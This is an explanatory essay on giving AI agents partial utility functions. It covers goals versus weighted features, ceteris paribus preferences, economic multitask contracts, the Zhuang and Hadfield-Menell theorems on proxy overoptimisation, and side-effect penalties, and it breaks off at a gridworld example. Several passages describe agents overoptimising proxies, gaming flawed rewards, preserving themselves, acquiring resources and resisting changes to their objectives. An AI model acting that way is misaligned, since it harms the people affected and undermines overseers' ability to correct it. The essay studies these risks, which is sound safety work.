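# Giving an AI agent a partial utility function instead of a goal state: how the gaps are filled and what goes wrong

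## Why rank features instead of naming a goal state

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions. An outcome is the result of those actions, either the state of the world when the agent has finished or the whole history up to that point. A designer can tell the agent which outcomes to aim for by naming a goal state, a condition that every outcome either satisfies or fails. *Preference*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example "Sam has coffee". The designer can instead write a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes she prefers. The agent then takes the action that leads to the highest number. If it is unsure what an action will lead to, it takes the action with the highest expected utility, the average of the numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is.

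Designers almost always build a utility function from features rather than by scoring whole outcomes one at a time. A feature is one respect in which outcomes differ and that someone may care about, such as how good the coffee is, how long Sam waits for it, or how much of it spills. A designer's true utility function would include everything she cares about, properly weighted. She nearly always writes down a partial utility function, which includes some of those features (the stated features) and omits others that also matter to her (the unstated features).

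Researchers in automated planning, working mostly in the 1990s, developed the case for using features despite the gaps they leave in a utility function. Their argument starts from the limits of goals.

### What a goal leaves undecided

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions. For a long time, planners were normally given a goal, and any plan that reached it counted as a success. In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) found 67 papers from three planning conferences between 1992 and 1996 that had working algorithms and a clear definition of success. Of these, 55 defined success only as reaching the goal.

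*Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) points out that a goal only splits the possible outcomes into two classes. A planner therefore has no basis for choosing between two plans that both reach the goal, or between two that both miss it. The paper's example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which the monkey has bananas differ in how long it took to get them, how many there are and how good they are, whether the monkey slips on a peel, and even whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are worse for the monkey than many without. A monkey that attends only to having bananas can end up far worse off than it needed to be, and an analyst who judges success by the goal alone will find nothing irrational in what it did.

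Haddawy and Hanks state the same complaint mathematically. An agent that maximises the probability of reaching its goal also maximises expected utility only when utility is a step function, with one high value for every outcome that satisfies the goal and one low value for every outcome that does not. A step function cannot represent the preferences of someone who would rather have a delivery slightly late than never, or who cares how much fuel the truck burns.

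Adding more goals does not help if the agent reads each one as absolute, meaning that every outcome that achieves the goal is at least as good as every outcome that doesn't. For example, someone might ask a robot for three library books but be glad of two if the third is out on loan. If each book is an absolute goal, returning with book 1 alone is at least as good as returning with books 2 and 3, because that pair lacks book 1. Returning with books 2 and 3 is at least as good as returning with books 1 and 2, because that pair lacks book 3. It follows that book 1 alone is at least as good as books 1 and 2 together. *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) proves the general result, called the "No tradeoffs" theorem. However many independent goals of this kind the designer lists, she can distinguish only total success, partial success and total failure, and all partial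 successes count as equally good.

Goals have real advantages, which their critics acknowledge. A goal is short, it lets a planner work backwards from the condition to the actions that would produce it, and it determines when to stop. A planner that has only a black box that returns the better of two finished outcomes can do little except build complete plans one after another and keep the better one each time, with no hint about how to repair a plan that is nearly good. In this sense, an arbitrary utility function is too general to be useful. Planning researchers wanted something more expressive than a goal that could still be broken into parts.

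### Why features are easier to state

A designer can rank features without knowing which outcomes are possible. Brafman and Domshlak, in *Preference Handling*, observe that someone who searches a large database, or sends a robot to Mars, wants the best result available but does not know what is available. If she has to describe the result in advance, she will either ask for something unachievable and get nothing, or ask for too little and get a result the system could easily have improved on. A shopper can revise her request after a disappointing answer, but the controller of an autonomous agent that has already left often cannot. Both can still say in advance that cheaper is better and sooner is better.

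Then there is the arithmetic. Twenty yes-or-no features combine into 2^20, or 1,048,576, different outcomes. A designer who scored one outcome every second, day and night, would need twelve days. Thirty such features give more than a billion combinations, as the textbook notes in its section *Representation*. But suppose that utility is additive, meaning that it breaks up into a sum with one term for each feature:

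u(x1, ..., xn) = f1(x1) + ... + fn(xn)

Here x1 is the value of the first feature and f1 is a function of that feature alone. Twenty features need twenty terms, each with two possible values, so specifying the utility function takes forty numbers instead of about a million. In general, n features take 2n numbers instead of 2^n.

The textbook's treatment of *Factored Utility* simplifies this further. Each feature gets a local utility that runs from 0 at its worst value to 1 at its best, multiplied by a weight, and the weights sum to 1. To find a weight, the designer holds the other features fixed at any values she likes and considers how much she would gain if that feature went from worst to best, so she only has to think about one feature changing at a time.

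Suppose an agent making Sam's coffee weights taste at 0.5, speed at 0.3 and tidiness at 0.2. One plan produces superb coffee (1.0) at middling speed (0.5) and leaves a mess (0), so its utility is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65. Another produces mediocre coffee (0.4) at the same speed and leaves the kitchen spotless (1.0), for 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.55. The agent makes the superb coffee, because the better taste adds 0.30 and the mess loses only 0.20. Under the goal "Sam has coffee", the two plans would tie. Under the stricter goal "Sam has superb coffee and a clean kitchen", both would fail, and again the agent could not choose between them. Unlike a goal state, a weighted sum of features specifies how much of one feature to give up for another and counts partial success.

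The additive form relies on a strong assumption, that a given change in one feature is worth the same whatever the values of the others. Brafman and Domshlak remark that if a person with additive preferences likes milk in her coffee, she must also like milk in her tea. The textbook gives two travel examples that an additive function cannot represent. A flight and a hotel room for the same day are complements, because each is worth more when the traveller has the other. Two outings on one day may be substitutes, if the traveller would enjoy either but not both.

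The standard fix is to let a term depend on several features at once. For a traveller who wants a beach and outdoor pools in summer but a city and a sauna in winter, the value of a holiday could be the sum of one term for location and season and another for facilities and season. Economists and computer scientists call this generalised additive independence. It can represent any preference ordering, because a single term can cover all the features, but then the designer has to fill in the million-row table again. The method is useful when features interact only within small groups.

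Goals can conflict in practice even when utility is additive, and this kind of conflict is easy to mistake for an interaction that breaks additivity. Haddawy and Hanks imagine a truck that should be clean and at the depot by noon, when the only road to the depot is muddy. No plan can achieve both goals, but the owner's utility is still additive if a clean truck is worth as much to her when it is late as when it is on time. The agent's model of the world, rather than its utility function, has to represent the effect of the mud.

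Features are easier to state than finished outcomes, but people can still leave out ones they consider important. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports a study of MBA students, who should have done well at listing their objectives for choosing a business school because they had all recently chosen one. The students wrote down every objective they thought relevant, then ticked the relevant ones on a master list of 28. The 62 students who completed the task properly ticked 13.6 objectives on average, but had written down only 6.0 of these themselves and recognised the other 7.6 only when they saw the list. This probably overstates the gap, because a checklist encourages people to tick items. The students' rankings are stronger evidence that they overlooked important objectives, since 71% had failed to write down at least one of the five they ranked highest, and 10%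 had missed the one they ranked first.

A designer can truthfully say that each feature on her list makes an outcome better without being able to say that the list is complete. This is normal for feature lists, and there is no obvious reason why the rubrics that developers now use to grade language models should be different.

### A goal as a preference with all else equal

By redefining goals, Wellman and Doyle showed that precise conclusions can follow from an unfinished list. Under their definition, an agent has bananas as a goal if it prefers having bananas to not having them when everything else is the same. Philosophers and economists call this a ceteris paribus preference, from the Latin for "other things equal".

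The definition runs as follows. Describe each outcome by a pair. The first member records whether some condition g holds. The second, which Wellman and Doyle call the residual, records everything else. Then g is a goal if, for every value b of the residual,

(g, b) is at least as good as (not-g, b)

whenever both combinations are possible. It is a strict goal if g is actually better for at least one b. The monkey with bananas and a bruise is at least as well off as the monkey with no bananas and the same bruise. Whether it is better off than a monkey with no bananas and no bruise is a question on which the goal has no bearing. Circumstances can make a goal irrelevant, as the definition allows, but they can never reverse it.

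Several goals together give a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes unordered. One outcome ranks at least as high as another if it satisfies every goal that the other satisfies and both have the same residual. The goals alone do not order any other pair. When every combination of features is possible, the partial order splits into separate orders, one for each value of the residual.

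Suppose the designer declares ten of the twenty yes-or-no features to be goals and leaves the other ten as residual. The million outcomes then fall into 1,024 groups of 1,024 outcomes each, and the goals rank outcomes only within a group. Of the roughly 550 billion pairs of outcomes, they rank about one in 9,250. Even if she declares all twenty features to be goals, they rank fewer than one pair in a hundred, because most pairs involve giving up one goal for another and she has not supplied any weights. An incomplete statement of preferences therefore leaves pairs unranked both because the designer left features out and because she gave no trade-offs among the features she stated.

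Better logic will not fill these gaps, because the goals don't contain the missing information. Doyle and colleagues proved that, for any two outcomes the goals do not link, there is a complete set of preferences that agrees with every goal and ranks the first outcome above the second, and another that agrees with every goal and ranks them the other way.

Wellman and Doyle also caution that achieving a goal need not raise expected utility. The designer prefers the goal with all else equal, but actions seldom leave all else equal, and the action that achieves the goal may also cause something bad. AI safety researchers call this kind of change to an unstated feature a side effect.

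### The raincoat

Ceteris paribus preferences settle little, and even that depends on how the designer divides outcomes into features. Wellman and Doyle show this with three statements about a person: she is wearing a raincoat, she is out in the rain, and her dog has no fleas. She prefers that the dog have no fleas, and she prefers not to be out in the rain. She prefers to wear the coat only when she is in the rain.

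With those three statements as the features, staying out of the rain and having a dog without fleas are both goals. Wearing a raincoat is not a goal, and neither is going without one, because her preference about the coat flips with the weather. No additive utility can represent her preferences, because the coat's term would have to be higher for "on" than for "off" to get the rainy days right, and lower to get the dry days right. This differs from the plane and hotel example, where the size of a gain varied but not its direction.

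Now describe the same outcomes differently. Keep the coat and the dog, but replace the feature "in the rain" with two others: "coat on and not in the rain" and "coat off and not in the rain". Leaving the dog aside, the four possible situations look like this:

| Situation | Coat on | Coat on, not in rain | Coat off, not in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the rain with the coat | yes | no | no |
| In the rain without the coat | no | no | no |
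| Dry day with the coat | yes | yes | no |
| Dry day without the coat | no | no | yes |

Wearing the coat is a goal if the person prefers it whenever two rows differ in the first column and agree in the other two. Only the two rainy rows form such a pair, because in the dry rows taking the coat off changes the other columns as well. She prefers the coat in the rain, so wearing a raincoat is a goal in this description. If the two new features describe rainy situations instead of dry ones, going without a coat becomes the goal, even though her preferences haven't changed. Wellman and Doyle prove more generally that whenever neither a condition nor its opposite is a strict goal under some description, and the person is not simply indifferent, one sensible redescription makes the condition a strict goal and another makes its opposite a strict goal.

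They suggest several fixes. The designer can build the condition into the feature, so the goal becomes "either I am not in the rain or I have my coat on". She can state the goal conditionally, for rainy outcomes only. Or she can identify the more basic thing she wanted, which is to be dry. The last option is the most attractive but also the hardest, because she has to know why she wanted the coat. If she instead lists "coat on" as a feature, the agent will put her coat on her even in dry weather.

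### From statements to numbers

Planning researchers needed systems that could act on such statements, and they filled in what was missing in different ways.

Haddawy and Hanks kept the goals and combined them in an additive utility function. In the simplest version of their model, utility is a weighted sum of one term for each goal plus a term for what they too call the residual, which covers time, fuel, wear on equipment and money. Goals no longer have to be all-or-nothing. For example, delivering three tons of rock to the depot can be worth more than delivering two, while delivering less than two is worth nothing. A delivery can also lose value with each hour past its deadline. Conditions that are valuable only together, such as a truck being fuelled and being loaded, go inside a single goal so that the value of one can depend on the other. The residual term lowers the utility of slow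 plans, such as one in which the monkey takes all day to get its bananas. But it covers only the costs the designer thought of, so a harm that belongs neither to a goal nor to a listed cost doesn't affect the utility at all.

CP-nets, which Brafman and Domshlak describe, stay closer to ordinary speech. The user makes statements about one feature at a time, and these can be conditional, such as "in a minivan, I prefer red paint to white." The system applies each statement only to pairs of outcomes that match in every other respect, then chains the results, which can rank cars that differ in several features. The network is a diagram with an arrow from each condition to the feature it governs, so the raincoat example would have an arrow from rain to coat. If the arrows never form a loop, the user's statements cannot contradict one another, and the system can find a best outcome in time proportional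 to the number of features. Determining whether the statements make one particular outcome better than another can be extremely hard, but the system can quickly put two outcomes in an order that the statements do not forbid, because it can fill any gap either way.

Preference statements in English can be ambiguous. "In a minivan I prefer automatic transmission" might mean that every automatic minivan beats every manual one, or that a typical automatic beats a typical manual. The ceteris paribus reading is the weakest of the natural ones. Brafman and Domshlak consider this an advantage, because an agent that assumes little is unlikely to draw conclusions the speaker never intended.

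*Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie and Doyle, 2002) turns preference statements into a numeric utility function. The method discards any feature that no statement mentions. It then draws a graph with a point for every combination of the remaining features and an arrow from the better point to the worse wherever a statement ranks the two, and uses the graph to assign utilities. The same graph allows many different assignments. In an example from the paper, the statements make only four comparisons among seven outcomes: 1 is better than 2, 3 is better than 4, and 4 is better than both 5 and 6. Outcome 7 appears in none of them.

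| Way of assigning utility | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest chain of worse outcomes below it | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of worse outcomes below it | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top score, less the longest chain above it | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| One of the possible complete orderings | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All four rows are consistent with everything the user said. Outcome 7 ties for best in the third row but is at or tied for the bottom in the others. An agent that maximises the third function would bring about outcome 7 as readily as any other outcome, while an agent that maximises the fourth would do so only if it had no alternative. The user expressed no preference that would favour one function over the other. Brafman and Domshlak warn more generally that picking one numerical function out of the many that fit means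 making extra assumptions about the user, which may be unwarranted.

### What silence about a feature can mean

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and any two numbers can be compared, so the function cannot leave a pair of outcomes unranked. If two outcomes differ only in unstated features, a function that uses only the stated ones gives them the same score. An agent that maximises it then treats them as equally good, which the designer may not have intended.

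McGeachie and Doyle give an example of this. A student looking for a programming tutor states only that, other things equal, she would rather have one who got an A in Software Engineering. One candidate got the A but has not graduated and will not work on Tuesdays. Another did not get the A but has graduated and is free on Tuesdays. Her ceteris paribus preference does not rank these two, because they differ in more than the grade. After the conversion, however, the agent scores tutors on the grade alone, since it is the only feature in her statement. The first tutor scores 1 and the second scores 0, so the agent books the first.

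Suppose the student has always had her lessons on Tuesdays. If she didn't mention the day, she might not care about it, in which case the agent has done well. Or Tuesdays might suit her and she never imagined that anyone would move the lesson, so the agent should have left the day alone. She might also have forgotten about the day, as the business students forgot some of the objectives they cared about most, and then the agent should find out before it books anybody. Or she may have no settled view on how a better grade weighs against a familiar day. In that case the two tutors are incomparable for her, meaning that she prefers neither and doesn't consider them equally good, so an agent that picks one as better is inventing a preference she doesn't have.

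Each of these is a gap-filling rule, a way for an agent to treat features that nobody mentioned. Any agent that acts will follow some such rule, whether or not anyone chose it. The same instruction leads to different bookings depending on whether the agent takes silence about a feature to mean "it does not matter", "leave it alone", "find out" or "not ranked".

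## The view that leaving features out is ruinous

An agent that maximises a function of the stated features alone treats every other feature as if it did not matter. For the student who wanted a tutor with an A, the worst this could cause was an awkward timetable. Some AI researchers think it becomes ruinous once the agent is capable, because the agent will find ways to raise the stated features that no person would consider, and will sacrifice whatever nobody mentioned to do so. People made this argument through stories for years before anyone proved a version of it.

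### Stories about wishes

The AI researcher Stuart Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He warns that people who care about one of those variables may find the result highly undesirable, and compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In an example from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, a robot is told to cook a tasty, high-protein dinner when there is no meat in the house, and it could cook the family's cat.

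The word "often" matters because an agent has no reason to change a variable that doesn't affect its objective, even indirectly. The robot has a reason to cook the cat, which is a source of protein, but none to repaint the kitchen. An unstated feature is in danger when changing it helps to raise a stated one, so anyone who holds this view has to explain why such connections should be common.

One explanation, from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), is that any outcome can be brought about in a great many ways, most of which nobody has thought to forbid. He imagines the Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair sees that his mother is inside a burning building. The device does not understand English, so the man selects her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further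 she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

Each patch to the wish rules out one bad outcome but leaves others possible. The man wanted his mother to go on living, but he asked only for her to be farther away. Even a wish for her to be alive would have left out her health, her state of mind, her contact with her family and, other things equal, the life of the family dog. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook such omissions because they never consider the plans that would expose them. He concludes that no wish is safe if it covers less than "an entire human morality". A more powerful device would make matters worse, because it could use a nuclear weapon, which would move her farther than a gas explosion.

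In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky objects to readers who cite the essay as a prediction that AI systems would fail to understand human values. His point is how much information those values contain, and so how much a designer has to get into the agent's objective. An agent could predict that the explosion would kill the mother and still cause it, if its utility function had no term for her life.

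Yudkowsky's later essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) makes a stronger claim about how much harm a single omission can do. A mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings that people enjoy but not what those feelings are about, so it would feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one value whose omission alone would empty the future of value, though he does not think this is true of every value. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with the essay's conclusion in a reply. Another reader pointed out that the conclusion depends on whether there are single values whose loss would be fatal, and left that question open.

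### Paying for what can be measured

Economists had already studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills that the tests measured.

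The paper's starkest result concerns a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or his attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the contractor finds an hour of attention equally hard wherever he spends it, and that the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if he gives no attention to the unmeasured part. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads him to put all his attention into punctuality, because only that raises his pay. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage with no bonus.

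Firms often pay people as this theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that piece rates are relatively rare in manufacturing, and that many of the firms that use them monitor quality carefully. In fast food, a franchisee keeps at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while the manager of a similar company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit incentive pay. On their account, a manager with a large sales bonus would neglect the restaurant's long-run value because someone else owns it. Other explanations are still possible, and they concede, for example, that bonuses for punctuality may be rare in home building simply because owners keep changing the design.

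The fixed wage does not work for AI agents. It works in the model because people will do some work without extra pay, and will direct that effort wherever the employer asks. An agent whose utility function gives every outcome the same number has no reason to do anything useful. The designer must specify some features for it to pursue, so she faces the problem that the homeowner could avoid.

### A model with a limited budget

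Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when a partial utility is bound to do harm. In their model, an outcome is a list of L numbers, one for each feature the designer cares about. Her true utility, U, increases with each number. She gives the agent a partial utility that depends on only J of the features, where J is less than L, and increases with each of them. AI researchers use the term "proxy" for an objective, like this one, that an agent optimises in place of the true utility.

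The features compete for time, money and attention. Having more of any feature uses up some of these resources, and a constraint rules out any combination that would take more than there is. Each feature also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The agent begins with the world as it is and changes it gradually. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about its route except that it stays within the constraint and that the agent's stated utility eventually reaches its maximum, or grows without limit if there is no maximum.

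They illustrate the model with a system that ranks content for users. The designer cares about ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and she values them equally:

U = A + B + C + D

Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the model represents as

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Because the features are squared, each additional unit of a feature uses more of the budget than the last. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designer states only A and B.

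In the paper, the feed starts with high diversity and well-being, as a chronological feed might. For illustration, suppose every floor is zero, A and B start at 2, and C and D start at 6. Suppose also that the agent always changes A by the same amount as B, and C by the same amount as D.

| Stage of the feed example | A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Stated utility, A + B | True utility, U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
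| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare budget left | 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Best outcome for the designer | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| True utility back where it started | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest stated utility | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The starting feed uses only 80 of the 100 units of budget, so at first the agent can raise revenue and quality without reducing anything else. After that, it can raise them only by reducing diversity and well-being. This is initially a good trade for the designer, because diversity falls by about 0.6 units for each unit of revenue gained. When all four features are at 5, the trade is one for one. When revenue is at 7 and diversity at 1, diversity falls seven times as fast as revenue rises. The agent still makes the trade, because its utility function includes revenue but not diversity.

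Researchers call this overoptimisation, which means continuing to increase a proxy after further increases start to lower the true utility. An agent that took a different route, such as removing diversity before changing well-being, might never pass through the best outcome, but it would reach the same final state.

### Why unstated features end at their floors

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that if the agent's changes settle to a final outcome, every unstated feature ends at its lowest possible value.

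To see why the theorem holds, consider a feed with well-being at 1, above its floor of zero. Lowering well-being slightly would free some of the budget, since every feature uses some, and the agent could spend that on slightly more ad revenue. The new feed would be possible, and its stated utility would be higher, because revenue has gone up and well-being is not in the function. The original feed therefore does not have the highest stated utility, so the agent would not settle on it. The same argument applies to any unstated feature above its floor.

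Stating a different pair of features does not help. If the designer states diversity and well-being instead, revenue and engagement quality fall to zero and U is again 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell checked every pair in their own version of the example and found that each one eventually leaves the designer worse off than she began.

They also point out that Theorem 1 does not by itself prove that the agent does harm, since an outcome with some features at their floors may still be good. If the feed had started with all four features at 2, the agent would have raised U from 8 to 14.14. A longer list of stated features can also be good enough without being complete. With zero floors, an agent with one stated feature finishes at U = 10, while an agent with three finishes at 17.32. That is above the designer's original starting point of 16, even though the fourth feature falls to zero.

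The size of the loss also depends on how the features combine in the true utility. If the designer's utility multiplied the four features instead of adding them, it would be 144 at the start, 625 at the best outcome and zero at the end. *Value is Fragile* describes a similar case, a future in which everything else loses its worth once a critical value is missing. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar assumption in their contractor example, where work that completely ignores the unmeasured part is worthless. Whether the features add or multiply depends on what people care about, not on the resource constraint.

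### When the loss has no limit

In the additive feed with zero floors, the agent can do no worse than 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell base their claim that a partial utility can lead to unlimited loss on their Theorem 2, which has two conditions.

The first is about trade-offs. For any level of true utility, the possible outcomes that reach at least that level must form a compact set, meaning one that includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result becomes either impossible or worse than that level.

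A simple case fails this condition. Suppose the only features are revenue and well-being, and their total cannot exceed 100. If the designer values them equally, the agent can swap well-being for revenue one for one forever, and her utility will stay at 100. The loss can grow without limit only if the swaps become worse for her the further they go.

The second condition is that at least one unstated feature has a low enough floor. If the first condition holds, then for any level of utility, however dreadful, there is a floor low enough that the agent will reduce the designer's utility to that level or below. If the floors are fixed, the loss may be limited, but no single limit holds for every possible floor.

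The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. An outcome is acceptable if it gives the designer at least the utility she named. Because the acceptable outcomes form a compact set, one of them has the highest stated utility. If the unstated feature's minimum is low enough, that feature can be lowered a little from this outcome and the freed resources spent on a stated feature. This raises the stated utility above that of any acceptable outcome. So if an agent's stated utility rises steadily towards its maximum, the agent must eventually leave the acceptable set for good.

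Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the first condition fails, they can construct a partial utility and a route by which the agent fully optimises it while the designer's true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

They present the feed as a case that meets these conditions, but a constraint on squares suits the model only for values of zero and above. The square of −3 is the same as the square of 3, so pushing well-being below zero would use budget instead of freeing it, and the agent would stop at zero however low the floor was. For losses to be unlimited, the constraint has to work differently below zero. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit by which diversity or well-being falls below zero frees one more unit of budget. The agent's losses in diversity or well-being then grow faster than its gains in revenue and quality, because revenue and quality are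 still squared in the constraint.

| Floor under C and D | A and B at the end (each) | Stated utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 14.14 |
| −14 | 8 | 16 | −12 |
| −50 | 10 | 20 | −80 |
| −350 | 20 | 40 | −660 |

When floors are deep, a nearly complete list of features is no longer good enough. Suppose the designer states revenue, quality and diversity and omits only well-being, which has a floor of −47. The three stated features end at 7 each, well-being falls to its floor, and U is 21 − 47 = −26.

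The paper's Proposition 1 gives circumstances that guarantee the condition on trade-offs. It uses a quantity called sensitivity, which is how much the true utility changes for each unit of budget spent on a feature. In the feed, the sensitivity of revenue is 1/(2A), so it falls from 0.25 when A is 2 to about 0.07 when A is 7. The condition on trade-offs holds if three things are true:

- Each feature's sensitivity never rises as the feature grows, and shrinks towards zero.
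- True utility and resource use are both sums, with a separate term for each feature.
- Another unit of a feature always costs at least some minimum amount.

These requirements are sufficient but not necessary. The first, on trade-offs, is not far-fetched, because diminishing returns, a familiar assumption in economics, largely meet it.

The assumption that omitted features can fall very far is harder to take for granted. Diversity can't fall below the point where every post in the feed is the same. The well-being of a community can fall much further, but the model also requires each further drop to free something the agent can use. An agent running a feed that already has all of its users' attention may gain nothing by making them more miserable.

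### What the argument takes for granted

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes the agent can lower an unstated feature without lowering the stated ones, but some features may be impossible to separate. Suppose the community's happiness depends only on meaningful conversations, so that well-being always equals engagement quality. The agent then finishes with revenue at 8.16, quality and well-being at 4.08 and diversity at zero, and U is 16.33 instead of 14.14. If diversity also always equalled revenue, all four features would finish at 5, which is the designer's best outcome, even though she never mentioned diversity or well-being.

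Holmstrom and Milgrom have a formula for this in the case of the teachers. If the teacher does not mind risk, the best bonus for an hour spent on basic skills is

bonus = v − w × d

Here v is the value to the school of another hour on basic skills, w is the value of another hour on higher-order thinking, and d is the number of hours of higher-order teaching that each hour on basics displaces. Suppose v is 10 and w is 8. If an hour on basics displaces half an hour of higher-order teaching, the best bonus is 6. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, and an hour on basics adds half an hour of higher-order teaching, then d is −0.5 and the best bonus rises to 14. When d is more than 1.25, the best bonus is negative, and the school should discourage teaching basic skills even though they are what it can measure.

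When two features rise together, a designer still has to ask whether the agent could raise one without the other. Communities with better conversations may be happier today only because nobody has searched for content that scores well on engagement quality but makes people miserable, and a strong optimiser will search for it. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI models exploit flawed training rewards, high scores go with genuine quality early in training, but this correlation fails later, when the model produces outputs unlike those for which the score was reliable.

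Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the agent optimises completely, and in the original feed the designer's net loss depends on this assumption. When A and B are at 7 and C and D at 1, the agent has reached 99% of the highest possible stated utility and the designer is exactly as well off as when she started, so her whole net loss comes from the last 1%. Stopping early is less safe when the floors are deep. With floors at −350, the highest stated utility is 40, and an agent that stopped halfway there would already have reduced U to −80, so stopping early protects the designer only if she has some idea of where to stop.

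One reader who replied to *Value is Fragile* agreed that relentless optimisation of an imprecise objective would probably produce a dull universe, but he thought this could happen only if a single agent gained an overwhelming advantage over everything else. Otherwise, agents with different objectives would compete. This competition might prevent any one agent's proxy from shaping the whole world, but it would not stop a ranking system from ruining the feed it controls.

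The objective in Theorem 2 never changes, whereas real designers notice damage and revise their instructions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under further assumptions, a designer who keeps updating the partial utility can make steady gains. Yudkowsky anticipates this reply by giving his Outcome Pump an Emergency Regret Button. The device steers away from any future in which the user presses the button, so when the man reaches for it, a burning beam falls and kills him. Russell makes the point less fancifully in a passage reproduced in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, by the research group AI Impacts. He says that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself in existence and acquire resources, because both help it to succeed at its task.

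Such an agent might also resist having its objective changed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their interactive solution works only if the agent does not interfere with the updates. How serious this is depends on how many of the agent's plans a correction would disrupt. An agent that pursues a goal over months might have many such plans, while a system that only picks the next post to display has none.

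This view depends most on the assumption that the agent is indifferent to anything unstated, which is only one possible rule for filling the gaps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent instead kept diversity and well-being at their starting values, a suitably chosen partial utility would rise only when the true utility rose too.

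## The view that unstated features should be kept as they are

Suppose an owner tells a robot to clean the floors and doesn't mention the vase in the hall. The robot could treat the vase as unimportant, or it could assume the vase is where the owner wants it. People have arranged much of the world to suit themselves, and they have often already changed or removed the things that bothered them. If an unstated feature is the way it is partly because of such choices, an agent that knows nothing else about it is more likely to make it worse than better by changing it.

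Another argument for caution applies even if the present state of the world is not especially good. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a hypothetical factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function, which scores what the agent does at each step. The designers can correct the function immediately, but the equipment stays broken. An agent that leaves unstated features alone gives its designers time to discover what they left out.

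### When gains in the partial utility are real gains

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this rule prevents overoptimisation. Let j stand for the values of the stated features and k for the values of the unstated ones, which start at k0. The designer gives the agent the partial utility

partial(j) = U(j, k0)

The partial utility function is her true utility function with every unstated feature fixed at its present value. If the agent may only bring about outcomes in which the unstated features k keep their present values k0, then U(j, k) = U(j, k0) = partial(j) for every outcome it can choose. Any gain in partial utility is therefore an equal gain in true utility (their Proposition 2).

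In the feed example, an agent that follows this rule stops when the spare budget runs out, with revenue and quality at 3.74 each and U at 19.48. U could rise from 16 to at most 20, so the designer gets 87% of the possible gain without mentioning diversity or well-being.

The rule can also prevent any gain. Suppose revenue and quality start at 2 and the other two features at 6.78, so that the feed already uses its whole budget and U is 17.56. The agent could raise revenue only by lowering quality, which would lose more than it gained, so it does nothing. A U of 20 is still possible, but only by reducing diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their result guarantees only that any gains over the starting point are real, and does not determine how large they are.

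The designer must also state trade-offs that are right for the current state of the world. This is easy when utility is additive, but the traveller who likes beaches in summer and saunas in winter would have to state what a beach is worth in the current season. The agent must also hold constant many features that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a difficult problem. AI researchers have tried to solve it by measuring an agent's overall impact on the world.

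### Counting what an action rules out

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

total reward = r − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here r is the reward for the task, the baseline is a state chosen for comparison, d measures how far the current state deviates from it, and β sets how heavily the deviation is penalized. They prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty is small enough that the agent will still break eggs for an omelette, but large enough that it won't break a vase to arrive a few seconds sooner.

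The made-up example below illustrates the measure d in a gridworld, a toy environment in which an agent moves between squares.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | agent starts here | vase | goal |
| Bottom row | empty | empty | empty |

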